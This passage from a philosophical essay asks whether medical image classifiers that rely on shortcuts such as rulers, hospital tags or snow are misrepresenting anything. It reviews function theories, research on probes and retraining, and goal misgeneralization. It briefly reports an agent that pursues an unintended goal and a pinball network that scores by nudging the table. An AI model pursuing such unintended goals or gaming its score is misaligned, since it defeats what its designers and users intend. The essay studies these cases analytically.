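However, the contribution theory has trouble with the broken smoke alarm. A dead sensor contributes nothing, so on this theory alone it would have no function to fail at. Some philosophers accept that result, and others treat a malfunction as a departure from what such parts typically do. Most of us would say that the sensor should respond to scattered light because its designer put it there to do so. Nobody put the ruler feature in the classifier for a purpose. If it stopped responding to rulers, the designers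 would be pleased, and we could call it broken only on the basis of its training history.

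## When a harmless mole beside a ruler is called malignant, is that an error?

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole beside a ruler, a classifier calls the mole malignant, and a biopsy finds no cancer. The classifier's answer was wrong, but it is harder to say which part of the classifier, if any, was wrong.

If misrepresentation is a failure of function, as teleosemantics holds, then whether the ruler feature misrepresented the mole depends on what the feature is for. If it is for detecting cancer, it misrepresented the mole. If it is for detecting rulers, it was correct, and the error comes from the weight that later layers give it. If it is for lowering the training loss, it did what it was selected for in training, but that may no longer help in this setting.

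The same choice arises for similar mistakes in the other two cases:

| Mistake | If the feature is for detecting the target | If it is for detecting the correlate | If it is for lowering the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malignant" for a harmless mole beside a ruler | Wrong: there is no cancer | Right: there is a ruler, but later layers give it too much weight | It worked as it did in training, where rulers tended to accompany malignant labels |
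| "Pneumonia" for healthy lungs at Mount Sinai | Wrong: there is no pneumonia | Right: the X-ray is from Mount Sinai, but later layers give that too much weight | It worked as it did in training, where pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH |
| "Wolf" for a husky in snow | Wrong: there is no wolf | Right: there is snow, but the output gives it too much weight for a wolf detector | It worked as it did in training, where only wolves had snow behind them |

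A feature whose function is to detect a correlate can still make mistakes. The ruler feature would be wrong if it responded to the teeth of a comb, and the snow feature would be wrong if it responded to pale sand. A feature whose only function is to lower the loss can stop helping when conditions change, but it can't be false.

A single false alarm doesn't show that the feature has stopped being useful. The two-cue classifier gave a benign-looking lesion beside a ruler a 69% chance of being cancer. This produced some false alarms in training, but it was the best estimate the two cues allowed. If half of a clinic's lesions were cancers and it put rulers beside a random half of all its lesions, only 20% of the benign-looking lesions beside rulers would be cancers, so an estimate of 69% would be too high.

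Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, quotes Fred Dretske's warning that without a determinate function, one can always "exonerate" a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate. For example, one could defend the ruler feature by saying that it was only ever supposed to indicate rulers.

### Did the classifiers have the wrong goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) judges the whole system rather than one feature. It suggests that we can interpret the same three cases as classifiers with unintended goals. Its table lists the intended goals as detecting tumours, pneumonia and wolves, and the "misgeneralized" goals as detecting rulers, the hospital and snow.

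They define the intended function as the mathematical function that pairs each input with the output the designers want. A scoring function measures how well a network does on the training data. Networks that follow different rules can score equally well on that data, as with the stars and moons.

They provisionally call a network capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

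One of their examples is a simulated agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because in the second the agent's abilities broke down as well.

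The classifiers fit these definitions less well than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues cite the 2018 letter for the ruler case, but a tendency to call ruler images malignant falls far short of detecting rulers well. The Heidelberg experiments provide a better test. When the 130 plain images are combined with the same 130 images carrying the worst of the six scale bars, the published rates imply that the rule "malignant if the bar is present" matches about 86% of the classifier's answers, while only about 52% of those answers are right about melanoma. "Detect the scale bar" is therefore the better description on this mixture, but "detect melanoma" is better on the plain images alone, where it matches 88% of the answers and the scale-bar rule matches 75%. Both results are consistent with the definition Shah and colleagues use, which makes a goal relative to a setting and accepts that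 several goals may fit the same behaviour.

In the ink experiment, "detect ink" matches about 66% of the classifier's answers across the images with and without ink, and "detect melanoma" matches about 71%, so the unintended goal is not the better fit. The classifier could clearly still detect melanoma, since a higher cut-off would have removed many of the false alarms. With the worst scale bar, the unintended goal fits well, but no cut-off would have restored the classifier's performance. A little retraining might have, in which case the scale-bar result would be a real example of goal misgeneralization.

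The pneumonia network did more than detect the hospital. If it had detected only the hospital, it would have given every Indiana patient the same score, for an AUC of 0.5, but the pooled network reached 0.815. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from cases where the feedback itself was faulty, as some of Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels were.

"Detect snow" describes the wolf detector's behaviour much better, but it is doubtful that the detector had the capability to recognise wolves. If quick tuning could not have taught it to do so from its simple features, then this was a failure of capability by Shah and colleagues' definition. Their table lists the capability in all three cases as "image feature detection", which is much less than being able to tell a wolf from a husky. The table also oddly lists wolves as the intended goal, although the experimenters wanted a snow detector.

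### A goal, or only a disposition?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that image classifiers have no goals, using the example of AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. On Dretske's theory of agency, a system acts when it has learned to produce an output because of what one of its internal states indicates. AlexNet seems to meet this condition, which Butlin takes as a reason to think that agency requires more. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but something can have a function without pursuing a goal, as a heart does.

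On Butlin's account, AlexNet lacks behaviour that it learned because of what the behaviour leads to. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, can acquire such behaviour. In a video game, a move may score nothing itself but make a high score possible later, and training can credit the move for that score. A classifier's training, by contrast, compares each output only with the label for that image, and calling one mole malignant has no effect on which mole comes next.

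By this standard, a skin classifier is disposed to give certain outputs for certain images, but it does not have the goal of detecting rulers or cancer. Shah and colleagues could accept that, since their definition doesn't require a desire or an internal representation of a goal. The forum post *think carefully before calling rl policies agents* is more cautious than either paper, and recommends calling even networks trained by reinforcement learning "policies", because to call a network an "agent" is to assume that training produced one.

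Whether we say a classifier has an aim or a disposition affects how we describe the false alarm. Someone who aims to find cancer and picks out a harmless mole has failed at their aim. But if the classifier only has a disposition that fits "detect cancer" on some images and "detect rulers" on others, the false alarm is not a failure at either task unless something else makes one of them the standard.

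### Wrong by its own lights

The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* discusses where such a standard could come from. ("Interp" is interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states mean.) One of the two speakers, Steve, considers an image classifier that labels a raccoon a cat. He says we can call this a misrepresentation "only because we have a background standard" that the classifier should pick out real cats. Similarly, a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents something only through its readers. Philosophers who want a physical explanation of meaning need a system that can be wrong by its own standard, without an interpreter to supply one.

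The speakers suggest a selected-effect answer, which looks at what training optimised an internal state to do. One of them, John, doubts that this is necessarily the right approach, but values it because it allows for errors, which mere correlation doesn't. For the ruler feature, though, the training history doesn't settle whether the feature was optimised to track rulers or malignant labels.

An unsigned reply to the dialogue rejects the appeal to function and looks at predictions instead. Suppose a "horse" neuron responds to a cow at night. If the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, they are wrong in an objective, physical sense. But if they think the torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black and white spots, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night", and there is no mistake.

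For the skin classifier, this test applies to the probability of malignancy, the only prediction the classifier makes. If 69% of the lesions that get a score of 69% are cancers, the ruler feature is contributing to good predictions, even when a particular mole is harmless. If the classifier gives those same lesions a score of 99%, or if the clinic now puts rulers beside every lesion, the predictions are bad. The test works even for a network with no history, such as an accidental copy. But somebody has to compare the predictions with the biopsies, and a classifier with fixed weights never receives the result. So the error, though objective, is not an error by the classifier's own standard.

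Another reply is that a thing's function depends on the selection it will face in future. The "horse" response to a cow is a malfunction if, for example, it disappears after a friend points out the horns. Likewise, the ruler feature would be malfunctioning if the next round of training were going to remove it, and working properly if rulers were going to remain useful.

### What would the system learn from its mistake?

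Buckner builds a full theory on the idea of looking forward. A representation's content is whatever it would probably track better in the system's environment if the system's own error correction revised it. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities can't show that she made a mistake. But she was very likely to learn the difference, so "kitty" already meant "cat" when she used it.

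The theory requires the system to detect its own errors. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and when it doesn't, they have evidence that something was wrong without anyone telling them the right answer. Buckner sets aside networks trained on labels because a programmer supplies the right answer, which is what the theory has to explain. This excludes the skin classifier even during training.

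Developers often freeze a classifier's weights before releasing it, which prevents revision. In Buckner's view, frogs that can never learn to ignore pellets likewise lack this kind of content, as the motto "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents" suggests. With the same weights, the commercial classifier would be fooled again by the worst scale bar.

Buckner adds that if a system can't improve even when it gets strong evidence of a mistake, we should not credit it with contents beyond what it could distinguish at its best. This favours saying that the frozen ruler feature represents something modest, such as ticks with a certain spacing, rather than cancer. The false alarm would then not be a misrepresentation by that feature. Buckner also allows for simpler kinds of content that come from natural selection or basic learning, so the theory doesn't rule out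 error in every sense.

An experiment with ravens shows what richer content might look like. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and then steal it. Later the ravens had to hide food themselves while a loudspeaker played raven sounds next door. When the peephole was open, they behaved as they did when another raven could see them, though no other raven was in sight. Buckner concludes that they represented being seen, not just the direction of a rival's gaze. A frozen skin classifier can't start using a new sign of cancer in this way, because it is limited to the cues it already has.

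One could count the developers as part of the system. If they collected the false alarms and retrained the classifier, its output "malignant" would probably come to track malignancy better. The ruler feature would more likely lose its weight than become a better cancer detector, so the output might be about cancer even if the feature was not. But the developers would then be detecting the errors, and Buckner's theory requires the system to detect them itself. The result would also depend on which images the developers used.

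The theory has an awkward consequence for people who can no longer form lasting memories. Such a person will never learn from mistaking a fox for a cat, but still seems to have made a mistake. Buckner could reply that the person can notice the mistake at the time and briefly correct it, which the skin classifier can't do.

### A stand-in for a concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, more cautiously describes what networks learn as functional concept proxies. A functional concept proxy is a structure that plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks but not in some task outside that set. It needn't be a single unit or something researchers can neatly locate.

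Boge's evidence includes a network that generates pictures. As researchers switched off more of the units associated with trees, the trees gradually disappeared from the pictures. To that extent, the units worked like a concept of a tree. But other units in such networks produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Nobody with a concept of a bed would connect beds with meaningless smudges, so Boge thinks the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

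Failures therefore show what a proxy lacks. Boge's example of an "erroneous" proxy is a network that played a video game of pinball better than people do. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then, without using the flippers, kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. A real pinball machine would have ended the turn after such rough treatment.

The ruler feature looks like a proxy for two concepts, malignancy and a ruler. On images like those in training, it partly serves the function of a dermatologist's concept of malignancy, but the two diverge when a harmless mole appears beside a ruler. It also matches the concept of a ruler imperfectly, because the six Heidelberg scale bars affected the classifier so differently.

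Boge thinks that the patterns a network learns have no content, so strictly speaking the false alarm can't be a misrepresentation. It is a sign that the proxy has been used outside the tasks where it works. But calling the pinball proxy "erroneous" reintroduces an outside standard. Nudging was an excellent strategy in the video game, which was all the network ever encountered, and Boge accepts that it was in a sense a valid solution. It is an error only if the network was supposed to play pinball as people play it on a real machine.

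### Which disagreements are about the network?

Examining the classifier could settle some of these disputes. It could show whether the feature responds to a ruler when there is no lesion in the picture, how much the feature raises the score, and whether later layers cancel its effect when the lesion looks harmless. A little retraining could test whether the false alarms go away, though Shah and colleagues leave open how quick "quickly tuned" has to be.

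Other disputes would remain even if everybody knew every weight and every training image. Someone will call the false alarm an error if they judge the feature against the biopsy, but not if they judge it against the ruler. Buckner and a defender of training history could agree that the weights are frozen but disagree about whether that matters. Butlin could agree with Shah and colleagues about everything a classifier does and still use "goal" differently. A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier can set these disputes aside, because the biopsy is the right standard for its patients.

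Where in the network the mistake occurred depends partly on the facts and partly on how we choose to describe the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a small circuit with four inputs. In one description, an internal variable records whether the third and fourth inputs match, while in another, the corresponding variable already contains the final answer. Both descriptions are accurate, and each can be worked out from the other.

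We can also describe the two-cue classifier's state in two ways, either by "ruler" and "lesion appearance" or by "ruler" and "total score", since each pair determines the other. For a harmless-looking mole beside a ruler, both variables in the first description are correct, so the fault must lie in how the classifier combines them. In the second description, the score is an internal variable and is already wrong. Geiger and colleagues hold that which descriptions to allow is closely connected to what a system represents, so knowing all the weights may not be enough to locate the error.

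## Can experiments or retraining settle what a feature is for?

An experiment on a skin classifier might show whether the network contains information about rulers, whether its output depends on that information, or why training kept the feature that carries it. These are separate questions, though people often take an answer to one as an answer to the others. A network can contain information without using it, and a feature that affects its output may have formed while it was learning a different task.

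### Reading information out of a network

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal states instead of on images. To look for information about rulers, they run photographs with and without rulers through the network, record the activity of one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart, leaving the network's own weights fixed. If the probe does well on new photographs, the layer contains something that distinguishes the groups.

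A probe trained to detect rulers from an image classifier's activations may be detecting something else. The probe is itself a trained classifier, so it can also learn a shortcut. If most of the photographs with rulers came from one clinic, the probe could succeed by detecting that clinic's lighting.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an ImageNet network to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses and buildings. Each probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without it. On new images the probes were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then collected each probe's false alarms, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had flagged, and trained a second probe to tell them from other pictures without the object. The second probes never saw the object in training, yet they detected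 it with 74% accuracy, which is about three-quarters of the first probes' advantage over guessing.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object. Some of that accuracy may instead come from resemblance between objects. A false alarm for "horse" could be a cow, and a probe trained on cows might respond to horses because of their shape rather than the field around them. Either way, a high score doesn't show that a probe detects the thing it is named after.

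*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026) examines MedCLIP, a model that learned to match chest X-rays with medical text. The researchers attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and trained them to detect collapsed lungs in 69,625 NIH X-rays. The final probe had an AUC of 0.839 on the test images, 0.840 on those with chest drains and 0.812 on those without.

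They also tracked each probe's confidence, measured as the distance of its estimate from 50%. Confidence stayed low through most of the network and then rose, mainly for patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients without one, it was higher for those with a drain. Earlier research with artificial marks had found that shortcuts confined to a small area raise confidence in the later layers, so the researchers took this pattern as a sign that drains were acting as a shortcut.

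This is weak evidence about MedCLIP. The distance from 50% doesn't show whether a probe's output was above or below it, and confidence also rose in the later layers for collapsed lungs without drains, as it would if those layers detected the disease rather than drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and the researchers found drains in three images labelled as having none. The most serious problem is that only the probes were trained on the NIH labels, so a probe may rely on drains because of the correlation in its own training images, even if MedCLIP makes no use of drains.

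### From information to dependence

Achara and colleagues show that a patient's sex can be almost equally easy to read from two networks even when one depends on it much more. They trained networks on sets of 10,000 X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. In the most skewed set, all but 50 images showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The balanced set contained 2,500 images of each combination of sex and disease. For one common type of network, a probe could read the patient's sex from the skewed version with an AUC of 0.924 and from the balanced version with an AUC of 0.909, although the skewed version did much worse on its weakest combination.

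They also removed the direction in the skewed networks' activity that carried the patient's sex, and this did not affect how well the networks classified images. The networks may have had the same information in other directions, or the probe may have found a direction that they weren't using.

Their own method, OSCAR, compares the image regions that affect the tested network with those that affect a balanced network and a sex classifier. For each network, the researchers make a heat map of every test image, divide it into blocks and rank the blocks by average heat. They then take each block's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network. Finally, they measure how closely the tested network's ranking matches the sex classifier's, after allowing for what both share with the balanced network's.

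For the most skewed X-ray set, this correlation was about 0.91. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more men with fluid and women without it, so OSCAR tracked a change that the probe barely detected. But OSCAR compares where in an image the networks respond, rather than which properties they respond to. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may help networks to recognise a patient's sex, and these shadows can overlap with the lungs. Two networks could therefore respond to the same block for different reasons.

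Researchers can test dependence more directly by changing the image, as the Heidelberg team did when it superimposed scale bars on lesions. They can also change the network's internal state. With two photographs of the same mole, one with a ruler and one without, they can run the classifier on the photograph without the ruler but set the suspected ruler feature to the value it had for the other photograph. If the output switches to "malignant", the output depends on that feature.

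Geiger and colleagues use interventions of this kind to define when a network carries out a simpler computation. A simple model might have three variables: "ruler", "lesion appearance" and "diagnosis". It is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. A variable often doesn't correspond to a single unit. In one network that compared pairs of objects, researchers found the expected variables only in combinations of units, after rotating a layer's activity. Researchers have to judge how much rearranging to allow, because very permissive rules would let too many descriptions fit.

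Some researchers use three conditions to decide whether an internal state represents something in a task. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. Researchers can look for the information with a probe and intervene to test whether the system uses it, but it is harder to establish that the state can misrepresent the thing.

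Suppose a network judges whether two faces have the same expression. One pair with different expressions puts it into the state that normally goes with matching pairs, so it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the state misrepresents the pair as matching, but the description "matching, or this one odd pair" fits the network exactly and leaves no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require preferring a less accurate description to a more accurate one. They mention two possible reasons for this preference. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler description might be more useful for prediction.

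Neither reason gives much support to the view that a ruler feature represents cancer. In the two-cue classifier, "there is a ruler" describes the ruler cue perfectly, while "the lesion is malignant" is wrong for 10% of the images and is no simpler. A classifier with fixed weights also doesn't correct itself, although its developers might correct it. On this approach, experiments on the finished network support the reading "ruler", but they don't explain why training kept the feature.

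### Replacing the last layer

A network that relies on the background may have failed to learn about the object, or it may have learned about the object but given it too little weight. To investigate this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a network already trained to recognise objects on ImageNet and trained it further on versions of the Waterbirds data that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested it on birds in scenes and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately or, for grey backgrounds, on whichever of the two kinds of bird it classified less accurately.

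| Training images with a matching background | Birds in scenes | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had seen no mismatched backgrounds in training recognised birds well once the background was removed. A network's score for a picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as the two-cue classifier adds the ruler to the lesion.

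Next, they replaced the last layer, which combines the features into an answer. They kept the earlier layers fixed and trained the new layer on about 500 images, with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in the original training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been helping with the common combinations.

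The small balanced set could not have taught the network about birds by itself. Training every layer from scratch on that set gave only 35.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. So the earlier layers must already have contained the information about birds, and the old last layer had given the background too much weight.

Most of that information came from ImageNet, however. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the balanced set to fit a new last layer to the network before it had seen any Waterbirds training images. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst combination. Training the earlier layers on Waterbirds beforehand raised this only to 92.9%. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained only on Waterbirds, starting from random weights, reached just 53.9% with a new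 last layer. Training on Waterbirds also had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be decoded with a probe. This training seems mainly to have changed how much weight the network gave to features it already had, as the wolf training did with Inception's features.

Other tasks required more new learning. In photographs of celebrities, a person's sex can act as a shortcut for hair colour. A classifier with a new last layer fitted to ImageNet features was 73.1% accurate on the worst combination of sex and hair colour, and training on the faces first raised this to 88.3%. For collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays, where drains are the shortcut, Izmailov and colleagues found that a new last layer often brought little improvement. They suggest that the old layer had already weighted the features correctly.

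Features that formed because they helped with one task can carry information about another, so finding information in a network may reveal little about what training rewarded. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with a control experiment. They used the same kind of two-part picture as the experiment with digits above cars and trucks, and also tried sevens and nines in place of the vehicles. When the two parts always matched in training, networks again relied on the easy digit (a zero or a one) alone. Yet with a new last layer, they could tell sevens from nines 99% of the time on the combination with the lowest accuracy. The researchers then trained a network on only the easy digits, so it had no reason to learn about sevens and nines. With a new last layer, this network reached 92.5%. When the harder images were coats and dresses, or cars and trucks, the control did about as well as the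 network trained on both halves.

### Sticking plasters on moles

Last-layer retraining had less clear results on skin lesions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used ISIC images in which nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin beside them. The researchers digitally added patches to malignant images for retraining and testing. They retrained the last layer on 240 images, half malignant and half benign, with patches in half of each group. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

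| Test images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch present | 100% | 95.8% |

After retraining, the network found many more of the cancers without patches, but it also raised more false alarms. Both changes may have little to do with patches. Adding a patch to a cancer had hardly changed the original network's accuracy (65.0% against 64.4%), so patches were not the reason it missed those cancers. The original training set contained over seven times as many benign lesions as malignant ones, while the retraining set contained equal numbers. That shift in balance alone would make a classifier more likely to answer "malignant".

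The high scores on images with patches are also suspicious. Every patch beside a cancer was added digitally and every patch beside a benign lesion was real, so the new last layer could have learned another shortcut by telling added patches from real ones. The paper doesn't test for this.

Le and colleagues also examined individual units. Some responded to the lesion and some to patches or edges. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. The retrained layer still used some of these mixed units, and changing a unit's weight can't keep its response to lesions while discarding its response to patches. This evidence comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. If the maps are right, asking whether a mixed unit's function is to detect the lesion or the patch may assume a division that the network doesn't have.

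### Did the features get a new function?

Training a new last layer changes how the network uses a feature but not what the feature responds to. The bird features probably kept an earlier function, since ordinary training had also given them some weight for telling waterbirds from landbirds. The second round of training gave them more weight because they predicted the label on images where the background didn't.

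Features that lose their weight in retraining are a harder case. In their own Waterbirds experiment, Le and colleagues found that retraining set an average of 65% of the last layer's weights to zero. Suppose one of these weights belonged to a feature that responds to water. The feature would still respond to water but no longer affect the answer. If a part's function is its contribution to the system, this feature now has no function. If function depends on a part's whole history, the feature keeps its old function. If only recent selection counts, it has lost that function, just as a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. All three theories fit the same facts about what the feature now does, so further experiments on the network could not decide between them.

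Other methods change what training rewards from the start. Müller and Berens trained networks on X-rays in which the patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs 95% of the time. Each network reduced an image to four numbers and had to predict the disease from one pair and the patient's sex from the other. Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of sex and disease so that sex no longer predicts the disease. Disentanglement adds a penalty to the loss when the two pairs are statistically dependent. The table shows how well some of the networks detected fluid in test images with the correlation reversed, and how often a probe could identify the patient's sex from the pair meant for the disease, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

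| Training method | AUC for fluid | Sex identified from the disease pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.85 | 52% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) with rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |

Mutual information and distance correlation both measure dependence, but the choice between them matters, because distance correlation without rebalancing achieved an AUC of only 0.49. Rebalancing and the best disentanglement methods did equally well on AUC. But rebalancing left a good deal of information about sex in the numbers the network used to predict the disease, even though the network relied on that information less.

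These networks started from random weights, so each method produced new features with their own training history, and no existing feature gained or lost a function. In the rebalanced network, detecting sex no longer helped to predict fluid, so the information about sex left in the disease pair is probably a side effect. The other pair was trained to detect sex, so the property that was a shortcut for the disease pair was an intended target there.

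*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) proposes a method that can adjust a network's outputs without changing any of the network itself. Suppose 75% of the training images with a chest drain show a collapsed lung, but only 25% of those without a drain do. Adjusting both groups to a prevalence of 50% divides the estimated odds of a collapsed lung by three for patients with drains and multiplies them by three for patients without. An estimate of 60% for a patient with a drain becomes 33%, and an estimate of 40% for a patient without one becomes 67%, so the second patient now ranks above the first.

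This adjustment raised the AUC to 0.73 on images with either the drain or the disease but not both, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on images with both or neither. The test used only 100 images. The adjustment overshot with two large ready-made models, which then did better on the first group of images (0.87 and 0.89) than on the second (0.76 and 0.73).

The adjustment removes much of the drain's influence from the number that reaches the doctor, but the drain feature keeps its training history and its effect on the network's own score. Making the adjustment requires knowing whether the patient has a drain. If developers took that information from the network's own drain feature, the feature would gain a second use in correcting the score. That use would succeed only if the patient really had a drain, which would strengthen the case that the feature represents drains.

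### What a record of training could add

Two classifiers with identical weights can have different histories. Training on the two-cue images ends with a ruler weight of 2.20, whatever the starting weight. Suppose one classifier starts at zero, so training on skin images builds up its reliance on rulers. Another starts at 5, left over from an earlier task in which rulers mattered more, and training on the same images lowers its weight to 2.20. Skin training strengthened the ruler feature in the first classifier and weakened it in the second, but no probe or intervention could distinguish the finished classifiers.

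A record of training could distinguish them if it included the images and labels, the order in which the network processed them, and copies of the weights saved during training, which show when a feature appeared. Experiments on the finished Waterbirds network established that it had information about birds, but finding out where most of that information had come from required testing the earlier ImageNet version.

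The record could also show which images strengthened a feature. Researchers can calculate how much each image raised or lowered a weight at each step, then add up these changes for each kind of image. For a ruler feature, the totals might show whether most of the support came from cancers that the other features had missed or from mislabelled harmless moles. For the pneumonia network that learned nine diagnoses at once, they could show how much of a hospital feature's support came from the pneumonia labels and how much came from the labels for fluid or an enlarged heart. The totals would be only a rough guide, because the effect of each change depends on all the other weights at the time. They also wouldn't show whether an image with both a ruler and a "malignant" label strengthened the feature for detecting the ruler or for detecting the label.

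Researchers who have the original images and settings could also repeat the training with one thing changed. For example, they could make rulers equally common beside malignant and benign lesions. If the ruler feature then didn't gain weight, the original correlation would explain why it had gained weight before. The experiments with pasted microscope lenses and with different rates of pneumonia at two hospitals used this method, as did the series in which Achara and colleagues gradually balanced the sexes. Because these experiments varied the training itself, they are better evidence of what training selected for than any probe of a finished network. Each version of the training needs several runs, since networks that start from different random weights can learn different features.

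Some of the relevant history happens outside the training algorithm. A company's reason for keeping one version of a classifier over another can't be recovered from the weights, so only the company's records could show it.
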